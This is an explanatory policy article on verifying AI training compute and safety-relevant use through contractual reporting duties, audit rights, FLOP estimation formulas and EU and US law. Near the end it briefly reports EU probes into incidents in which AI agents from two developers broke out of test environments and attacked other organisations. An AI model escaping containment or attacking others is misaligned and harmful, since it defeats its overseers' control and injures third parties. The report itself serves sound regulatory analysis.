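# Audit rights and reporting duties for verifying AI training compute and safety-relevant use in provider contracts

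## What providers know and what customers and regulators cannot see

A reporting duty is an obligation, in a contract or a law, to disclose specified facts on a schedule or after an event. An audit right lets a party check what the other side reported by inspecting records or systems or interviewing staff, either itself or through an auditor. Both are common in deals where one side knows much more than the other. In AI, regulators, researchers and customers want them mainly to find out how much computation a company used to train a model and what happens once people use it.

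### Training, inference and the units for counting them

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a developer runs examples through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output improves. During inference, which follows training, someone gives the finished model a question and it computes an answer. Both run on specialised chips in data centres, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips at once.

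Engineers count this work in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, typically an addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies each year on what they make public (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for extra obligations at 10^25 FLOP, about seventeen times as much.

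Most customers never have a copy of the model. Their software sends requests and receives answers through an API, an interface to a model that runs on the provider's machines. The model writes its answers in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words, and the provider usually charges a fixed price for each token. A token count therefore shows how much a customer used the model, but not what they used it for.

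Lawmakers care about training compute mostly because it correlates with capability and can be measured. As developers use more compute for training, the model's prediction errors fall fairly regularly, which is why *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes compute as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that a developer can estimate training compute before the model exists, and that the company running the data centre may be able to check the figure.

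Training compute is a rough sign, though. The California report also points out that models for different media need vastly different amounts of compute, that better algorithms keep changing what a given amount can achieve, and that the figure doesn't reflect how widely people adopt the model. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time per question, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, single out as a problem for thresholds based on training. *Beyond Training* (2026) seems right to conclude that training compute is a useful first screen for powerful models but no substitute for rules about what happens after training.

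This is why there is interest in safety-relevant use, meaning the facts about a model's use that bear on risk: the volume of use, the misuse that the provider has detected, the high-risk applications that rely on the model, and use inside the provider itself. Wan and colleagues score companies on several closely related disclosures, such as the amount of usage, the largest government contracts and how often the company enforces its usage policy. Reports should probably also cover use inside the provider, which is easy to overlook. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, so a report limited to public products could leave out a provider's most capable model.

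### Who reports to whom, and who can see what

Disclosures occur in three relationships. A model provider, which develops a model or sells access to it, reports to its customers in contracts, documentation and invoices. A cloud provider, which rents out the chips, holds records about the developers who rent them. A regulator may demand information from either, usually once a model or a customer's computing use passes a legal threshold.

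In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) focus on the cloud provider's role as an intermediary. They compare the provider to a bank, which keeps records, verifies who its clients are and can question a suspicious transaction. They also observe that far fewer companies can host the training of a leading model than can run a bank, which would make supervision easier.

| Party | Can observe directly | Must take on trust |
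|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its training data, code and test results; the requests that its own machines answer | What customers do with the answers; how others use copies of the model on their own machines |
| Customer | The answers, the invoice and whatever the provider publishes | Training compute; which model produced the answer; how many tokens it really took |
| Cloud provider | Who rents which chips and for how long; often power draw and network traffic too | The purpose of a job, since code and data stay private; any work on another company's chips |
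| Regulator | Filings and public documents | Nearly everything behind them, unless it has powers to inspect |

Much of the case for outside checks rests on the cloud provider's row. Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and held six interviews with the companies between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, some of which a customer can fake. Providers also log the hardware a customer requested and the hours of use, which the customer can hardly alter. Measurements such as power draw fall in between, because a customer could restructure a job to disguise it, though this would probably slow the job down. Cloud providers typically cannot inspect a customer's code and data, because they deliberately build their services to prevent it.

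A cloud provider may not know what a customer is computing, but it can still know the maximum amount of computation a single job could have used. No job on the customer's rented chips can use more than the total computation those chips performed over the period. If that total is below a legal threshold, the customer cannot have crossed the threshold on that provider's chips, whatever code it ran. However, a developer could spread its work over several clouds. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of cloud providers' allocation logs, billing records and usage figures, acknowledges this gap and concludes that the providers would probably need a way to pool their information.

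Customers have much less information. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025. Nine named their compute provider, but only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. None gave detailed usage statistics for its model. The two exceptions offer limited reassurance, because IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, whereas Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model in the hundreds of millions. The developers of the models that use the most compute, according to outside estimates, disclose the least.

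Voluntary disclosure is not clearly increasing. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page, reports that the average score fell by 17 points in a year, to 41 out of 100, and that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. Some of the fall in scores must be due to the team making several criteria stricter that year, but some is due to companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

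Model providers themselves lack some information about the compute behind their models and how customers use them. Companies do not necessarily track the exact compute behind their models, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. A developer that trains on rented chips needs the cloud provider's help to report how much energy the job took, and their contract may forbid the developer to publish the figure. IBM and Writer told Wan and colleagues that they lack information about how intensively their business customers use the models and for what purposes. A duty to report such information achieves little unless someone also has a duty to collect it or pass it on.

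Regulators can in principle compel companies to answer questions, but they may be unable to check the answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and found that all three rely on companies to report their own compute figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a company had disclosed every training run it should have.

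The roles are also not always separate, because some companies are both cloud provider and model developer. Google and Amazon rent out chips and train their own models on them. Other developers have close partnerships with the companies that host them, as OpenAI has had with Microsoft. When a developer rents from an unrelated firm, an auditor can compare the two companies' records. When the developer owns the data centre, the usage logs and the training report come from the same company, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the report is accurate. Heim and colleagues argue that the rules should cover such in-house computing too, so that a company cannot avoid them by training on its own hardware.

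### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

Economists call this situation information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows facts that matter to the other but that the other cannot observe. Its two forms differ in timing.

One information gap concerns facts that already exist when the parties sign. By the time a hospital or a bank buys access to a model, the training is over. The provider knows how much compute it used, what data went in and which problems turned up in testing, but the buyer knows only what the provider chose to publish. In the standard economic account, the "market for lemons" (bad used cars), buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones will not pay extra for the good ones, so sellers of good products start to leave the market.

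*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) turned that account into an experiment. Participants chose whether to rely on AI systems from a pool that included some lemons, but they couldn't see which ones. They learned, but not enough, and used AI too rarely when lemons were scarce and too often when lemons were common. Partial disclosure improved results markedly by steering people away from the lemons. Under full disclosure, participants still relied on AI less than they should have. The result applies only loosely to provider contracts because the participants were consumers judging how well a system performs, not companies negotiating over training compute. It is still some evidence that an incomplete report can be worth demanding.

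The other form concerns the provider's conduct after signing, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. The provider decides how to run the model and meter its use, and the customer sees only what comes back. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives an example. A model asked where a conference will take place answers "Tangier, Morocco", producing "Morocco" as a single token. The same word can also be built from three tokens, "Mor", "oc" and "co", so a dishonest provider could report and charge for three tokens instead of one. The customer would see identical text. The example shows that overcharging is possible and hard to notice, but it is not evidence that any particular provider does it.

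A model's training compute can be a hidden fact for one party and hidden conduct for another. It is a hidden fact for a customer who buys access to the finished model, because it was settled before the contract began. The cloud provider that rented chips to the developer faced hidden conduct, because the training run took place during the rental. A customer can ask for a statement about past training once, before signing, and make the model provider liable if it is false. Conduct continues for as long as the contract does, so it calls for repeated reports and some way to verify them.

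### How a duty, a right and a trigger work together

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing of the most advanced AI developers as rigorous third-party verification of their safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments today do not meet that definition because they rely on public information and public products. Access alone may not be enough. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that auditors also need data and computing power of their own to run meaningful tests.

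All this is costly and intrusive, and few providers would agree to permanent inspection. Contracts can therefore include an audit trigger, a condition that permits or requires an audit. Heim and colleagues suggest something similar for regulation, with continuous monitoring for riskier activities and spot checks for less risky ones, including checks prompted by suspicious events. They compare the selective approach to tax audits.

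In a hypothetical case, a developer rents 8,000 chips for 60 days. Its contract with the cloud provider includes a reporting duty, which requires the developer to list its training runs and the chip-hours each one used at the end of the period. The contract also includes a trigger that allows the provider to send in an independent auditor if the listed hours fall more than 10% short of the hours billed.

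The developer lists three small training runs totaling 7 million chip-hours, but the bill covers 8,000 chips for 60 days, or about 11.5 million chip-hours. The list leaves out about 39% of the billed hours, well above the threshold that triggers the audit right. The auditor may now read the logs that record which job ran on which chips, and may question the engineers who ran those jobs. The missing hours may have gone to inference, or the chips may have sat idle while someone fixed a fault. There may also have been a fourth training run, or the three small models may have been stages of a single large one. The bill justifies an investigation but isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

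Chip-hours are easy to calculate with because cloud providers already bill in them. Applying a legal threshold set in FLOP also requires converting the hours rented into operations performed, and two honest parties can get different numbers.

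## How training compute is counted and how exact a report can be

Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires the chip's top speed, which is on the manufacturer's data sheet, and the share of that speed the job achieved. That share varies from job to job, and often only the developer knows it. A developer can also calculate FLOP without chip-hours, using the size of the model and the amount of text it processed.

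Both methods appear in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act's rules for models that can perform many kinds of task. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They are therefore a sensible starting point for drafting a contract, although they leave a fair amount unspecified.

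### Two formulas

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, and H is the peak performance of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the job achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

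The architecture-based method needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights, and D is the number of tokens the model processed during training. The formula suits dense large language models, in which every parameter is used to process every token.

Both formulas appear in an earlier article, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In a summary of that work, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues break the 6 down into 2 × 3. For each token, the model first makes a prediction in the forward pass. The chip multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass then works out how to correct the model. It takes about twice as many operations, because at each layer the chip must calculate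 how the error depends on both the parameters and the layer's inputs. The two forward and four backward operations add up to six per parameter, or three times the forward pass.

The shortcut is surprisingly accurate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), applies it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The result is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that allowed for the length of the training texts.

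Mistakes are more likely to come from the inputs. Mixture-of-experts models activate only part of the network for each token, so P should include only the active parameters. D should count a token each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's annex went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. A developer who reported the size of the dataset instead would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

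### A run close to the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. The European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) for this chip. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so at full speed the chips would perform about 2.56 × 10^25 operations. In real jobs they perform far fewer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish.

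The run comes to about 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation and about 1.03 × 10^25 at 40%, crossing the EU's threshold of 10^25 at 39%. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%, so someone who knew only the chip-hours could place this run anywhere from 5.1 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25.

Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and processed 15 trillion tokens. The architecture-based method gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This matches the hardware estimate at 35% and seems to settle the question in the developer's favour.

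But a match between the two estimates may be very weak evidence that they are correct. The usual measure of utilisation, as Erben and colleagues describe it, compares the tokens processed per second with the most that the chips could process for a model of that design. A developer who calculates U this way has already used P and D, so multiplying U by N, L and H just gives 6 × P × D again. Comparing the two estimates is a useful check only if U comes from another source, such as measurements on the chips.

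To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing everything would add roughly one more forward pass, raising the multiplier from 6 to 8 and the example's total from 9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission lets developers leave recomputation out, so an accurate report could be below the threshold even when an accurate measurement from the chips is above it.

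If faults stopped the run for 3 of the 30 days, and the developer measured 40% utilisation only while the job was running, L should be 27 days and the total drops to 9.2 × 10^24. H depends on the number format, since a chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever the format, so a report that combines the 16-bit peak with a utilisation figure based on the 8-bit peak would understate the total by about half.

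### What the 30% margin allows

Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They should document their assumptions and uncertainties. The European Commission says it allows this margin because precise figures are hard to get, for instance when a developer has to estimate compute before training is complete.

A report of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP is thus compatible with a true value anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. The range of possible values falls entirely below the threshold only if the reported figure is under about 7.7 × 10^24, and entirely above it only if the figure exceeds about 1.4 × 10^25. A report between those two values is not enough to determine which side of the threshold the model is on.

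In practice, a developer must notify the Commission if its central estimate reaches the threshold, and must otherwise keep monitoring its compute. The Commission asks for two significant figures in a notification, so the 40% version of the example would be reported as 1.0 × 10^25, which looks exactly equal to the threshold.

The wording may also be too generous. A developer that privately believed the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25 could report 9.5 × 10^24 and correctly claim accuracy to within 30%. The Commission surely did not intend this, and a contract can rule it out by requiring the developer to report its central estimate along with a range. The contract can also require every input to the formulas, so that the other party can redo the calculation and see how much the result changes if utilisation is 35% rather than 40%.

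### Which computation counts

The AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative training compute. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This clearly covers pre-training (the large initial run on broad data) and fine-tuning (the smaller adjustments afterwards). It is harder to tell whether the rule covers compute used for the work around those runs.

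Synthetic data is data that a model generates for use in training. If the data is not public, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer could not have selected the best 10 without generating the others.

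The training compute total need not include failed experiments, because they improve the model only through what people learn from them. It also need not include the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, in which another, usually smaller model learns from the parent's outputs. Nor must it include the compute used to train a reward model, which scores answers so that the main model can learn from the scores.

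Erben and colleagues proposed somewhat different rules. They would count computation that directly updates the final model or creates training inputs specific to it, and leave out anything a developer could reuse to train other models.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counts | Does not count if the data is reusable |
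| Generating public synthetic data | Need not count | Does not count if the data is reusable |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Do not count |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Need not count | Does not count, but running it to guide the new model does |
| Training a reward model | Need not count | Does not count if the model stays fixed, but running it does |
| Merging separately trained models | The training of all of them counts | A shared base counts once, plus each model's own further training |

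The row on private synthetic data could easily decide whether a model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the developer in the example had spent 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP generating private data, its total would be 1.05 × 10^25 under the Commission's rules and 9.0 × 10^24 under Erben and colleagues' rules. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. They object partly for practical reasons, since human-written data adds no such compute and an auditor can hardly tell from a dataset which parts a model wrote or how many drafts were rejected.

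The Commission's rules also give developers some choice in what they count. Rejected samples count but a failed experiment in generating synthetic data does not, so a developer could be tempted to describe a large rejected batch as an experiment. Read literally, the exemption for public data would let a developer exclude the compute used to generate a dataset by publishing it. Distillation allows the biggest gap, because a company could train a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, never release it, and use it to train a capable smaller model whose own count stays under 10^25. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of this kind encourages designs that comply on paper while avoiding its purpose.

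A contract that only requires the developer to report "training compute" can therefore lead to a good-faith dispute about what to count. The contract could refer to the Commission's annex, but it should give the version's date, since the Commission expects to change the list of exemptions as technology develops. It could instead refer to the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Erben and colleagues built on that brief. Whichever text the parties choose, they still need to settle what it leaves open, such as whether running a reward model counts when training it does not.

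Erben and colleagues would spare developers paperwork by excusing them from tracking minor operations in detail, as long as these make up less than 20% of the total compute. This tolerance is reasonable for a model far from the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but for a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, leaving out just under 20% could bring the reported figure below it.

Requiring the developer to list excluded computation in a separate part of the report would also help. A cloud provider bills for all computation, including failed experiments and reward models. If the report covers only the computation that counts toward the training total, it will not match the bill, and an auditor will struggle to tell a legitimate exclusion from a missing training run.

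### Reinforcement learning and continuous training

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Developers use this method heavily to improve reasoning. The 6 × P × D formula undercounts its compute because it covers only the tokens the model trains on, and much of the compute goes to generating attempts.

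Generating a token takes a forward pass, which is about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer generates ten attempts for each one it keeps, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every token kept, compared with 6 for training. A report that applied the formula only to the kept tokens would include less than a quarter of the computation. The Commission's rule on discarded samples suggests that all of this computation should count, although the annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning attempts by name.

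The ratio can be far more extreme, as in Erben and colleagues' example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP because the program searched many possible continuations, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. They would count the search toward training compute because the games' value depended on the model's state at that moment, and the games would have been much less useful for training a different model.

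Few developers have disclosed how much compute they use for training after the initial run. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers added only about 1% to the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. They also cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, went to training after the initial run. If the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in the example were only the first 80% of the training compute, the total would be over 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

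The hardware-based method works better here, because it includes the compute used to generate attempts as long as the developer counts the chips that did it. It fails when the developer generates data with another company's model through an API, since the developer has no records of those chips. It also cannot separate two jobs that share a chip, such as training one model while answering customers' questions with another. Erben and colleagues note that utilisation cannot be measured for each process individually.

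Some developers may be moving from separate training runs to models that they update indefinitely, which have no obvious point at which their training compute is final. The European Commission counts from the large pre-training run and treats all later development by the same company as part of the same model, even after release. The developer in the example could therefore truthfully report 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP at launch and cross the threshold a year later, after updates that added just over 11% to that figure.

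A contract for such a model should require a dated running total and specify how much further training triggers a new report. If another company takes over the model and continues training, it will need the original developer's figure to calculate its own total, and may be unable to get that figure unless the contract provides for it.

### Comparing several estimates

Erben and colleagues would require every developer to report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, so that a regulator could compare them. In 23 comparisons on models whose developers had published the necessary details, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues consider a gap of more than a factor of ten implausible enough to be evidence of non-compliance.

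They suggest using the geometric mean of the two estimates to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Their annex specifies the harmonic mean instead, which is about 6% lower when the estimates differ by a factor of two, so a contract that uses this method should state which mean applies. For the example at 40% utilisation, either mean gives about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

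Tenfold is a lax standard, because a developer could understate one of its estimates by a factor of five and stay well within it, and a model trained with five times the EU threshold's compute is very large. If the estimates differ by a factor of between two and ten, the developer should probably be asked to explain the gap, starting with the inputs to each formula, rather than be accused of misreporting. The Commission already has the power to demand such information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office issued the first formal requests on 29 August 2026, though these concerned safety, security and copyright.

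An auditor can also estimate chip-hours from electricity use. If each of the 10,000 chips in the example, together with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws one kilowatt, the run uses 7.2 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days. From that reading, the auditor can infer about 7.2 million chip-hours and would notice if the developer had reported 2 million. The data must be detailed enough to separate the training job from everything else in the building. Even then, energy data mainly helps check the number of chips and the hours they ran. To calculate FLOP, the auditor still needs a utilisation figure, and power per chip is too uncertain for energy data to distinguish 35% utilisation from 40%.

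A regulator can also estimate training compute from test results, because models trained with more compute tend to perform better. If a model does unusually well for its reported compute, the regulator would have reason to question the report. But better data and algorithms can also improve performance, so this method seems more useful for choosing which reports to examine than for correcting the reported figure.

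None of these comparisons can expose a developer whose false figures agree with each other. Suppose the developer in the example reports 15 days instead of 30 and 7.5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. At 35% utilisation, both formulas give 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the true amount, and they agree as well as before. If the developer also supplies the energy figure, it can halve that too. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not detect fraudulent reporting of this kind. An auditor needs at least one number that the developer did not supply to catch it, such as the cloud provider's record of the hours.

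## What providers must report, to whom and when

Developers seldom publish the inputs behind a compute figure, so outsiders usually get them only if a law or contract requires the developer to disclose them. The EU's AI Act requires a compute figure from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The main US state laws, in California and New York, use compute to determine which developers they cover, but the disclosures they require are mostly about safety practices and incidents.

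### Notifying the European Commission

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

The developer must also notify the European Commission. The deadline is two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026. The two-week period can therefore start before training ends, or even before it begins. Because companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts.

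In the earlier example, 10,000 H100 chips run for 30 days. The developer forecasts 35% utilisation, which gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and does not notify. After ten days it finds from its logs that utilisation is 40%, and it expects that to continue. The forecast rises to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold and must notify by day 24. The running total only passes 10^25 on the last day. A developer that wrongly counted the notification period from that day could wait until almost two weeks after the run had finished.

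The notification can be brief. The Commission asks for the compute figure and a description of how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. That may not be enough to redo the calculation, because the description need not include every input.

A developer can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the developer doesn't notify, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the developer. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. Customers can look up a model there, but the listing doesn't include the compute figure, and the Commission can add models for reasons other than compute.

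### Documentation for authorities and customers

Far more models fall under the documentation rules. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024, which is above that level but far below the threshold for systemic risk.

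According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers must keep technical documentation up to date, but they only have to give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Developers of freely licensed open-source models are exempt if they publish the weights and certain other information, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, these include the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the compute. This makes energy a weaker check on the reported compute, because an estimate derived from that figure will agree with it even if the figure is wrong. Anyone who receives the documentation should ask whether the energy consumption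 was metered.

Companies that build their own products on the model receive different documents, meant to explain its capabilities and limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which don't include compute, training time or energy. They include the number of parameters (P) but not the number of training tokens (D), so a customer can't calculate compute with the 6 × P × D formula.

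The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, makes the same division in more detail. Its documentation form marks who should receive each item. The AI Office gets training compute to two significant figures, and training duration in both calendar days and hardware days (chips multiplied by days). National authorities get only an order of magnitude for compute and a broad range for duration, which is too coarse to show whether a model near a threshold has crossed it. Companies that build on the model get none of these figures through the form.

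Hardware days are probably the most useful item on the form for checking a report. The 30-day run in the example comes to 300,000 hardware days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, which an auditor can compare directly with a cloud bill. Customers have to negotiate to get the same figure.

Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission if they think its developer has broken these rules. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the channel the AI Office opened for them and an anonymous one for insiders such as engineers and contractors. Insiders would be needed to identify a wrong compute figure, whereas customers can easily tell when documents are missing.

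### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, so some documents for these older models may not exist yet. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if those don't resolve its concerns.

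*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the formal powers escalate. The Commission can demand documents and information, then evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, and finally order changes or take the model off the market. According to Mondaq, a request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline and warn of possible fines.

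The European Commission's *Article 101* page puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. The same maximum applies to ignoring an Article 91 request, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission can fine a company even if it was only negligent. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that the Commission can fine a company for refusing or misleading it even if the company has broken no other rule.

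A developer might use the Commission's 30% margin to report a total below the threshold when its own best estimate is above it. If the Commission then asked for all of the developer's internal estimates and the developer supplied only the lower one, it could be fined for the incomplete answer alone.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, access to the machines that host the model, and everything the company's own employees can reach. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests.

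These powers, however, are for testing a finished model, which may be hosted on different machines from the ones that trained it. Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of premises only for certain AI systems under a separate article, so the Commission seems to depend largely on the developer's documents for evidence of past training compute. In a case about a false compute report, the power to demand information would probably matter more than the power to evaluate the model.

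Training records can remain relevant for years because the Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the conduct if it was continuous. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, and court proceedings can extend it further. A company accused of a breach gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings.

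The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Christoph cites a report in which Pour Demain, a European policy organisation, judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

None of the requests or cases made public so far is specifically about training compute. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler may be better placed to know because he represents model providers. The copyright questions in those requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

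Mätzler adds that the AI Office expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Both sets of criteria depend heavily on compute, so a company would need a compute estimate to show that it had checked properly.

Later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents in which their models broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three civil society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories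 argue that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as those about compute use.

### United States law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. This count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

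SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their compute figures, even to the state. Before releasing a covered model, a developer must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Unusually, this duty covers models that haven't been released to the public.

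New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to the California law, with the same compute threshold but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the strictest rules | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $500 million | Above 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $500 million |
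| Routine report of the compute figure | Yes, to the Commission | No | No |
| Deadline for serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's ban on false statements is also narrower than the EU's. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For the largest developers, it also covers such statements about whether they follow their own safety framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A false compute figure would probably break the law only if it also misled people about one of those subjects, for example by hiding that a model was large enough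 to need the tests in the developer's framework.

The United States briefly had a federal duty to report compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit peak. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly and extending them to plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

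No general federal duty to report training compute seems to have replaced it. The Next Web describes the White House as asserting control over who may use the most advanced models and demanding to review them before release, but access to a finished model is not a record of how the developer trained it. A customer of an American developer may therefore have to rely on its own contract, or on EU filings for an official compute figure.

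### Choosing the moment to report

Early reports give a regulator time to act, but their figures are less certain. Erben and colleagues identify six points in a model's development at which the developer learns more about its final compute. They stress that the timings are approximate and vary between companies.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of reporting then |
|---|---|---|---|
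| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough model size and the most compute available | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | The design, the amount of data and a preliminary plan | Compute still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Results from smaller test runs | The method may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips reserved for it | Little time for regulators to prepare |
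| Start of training | Day 0 | The first measurements from the real run | Too late to prevent the spending |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | The final figure | Too late for any preventive step |

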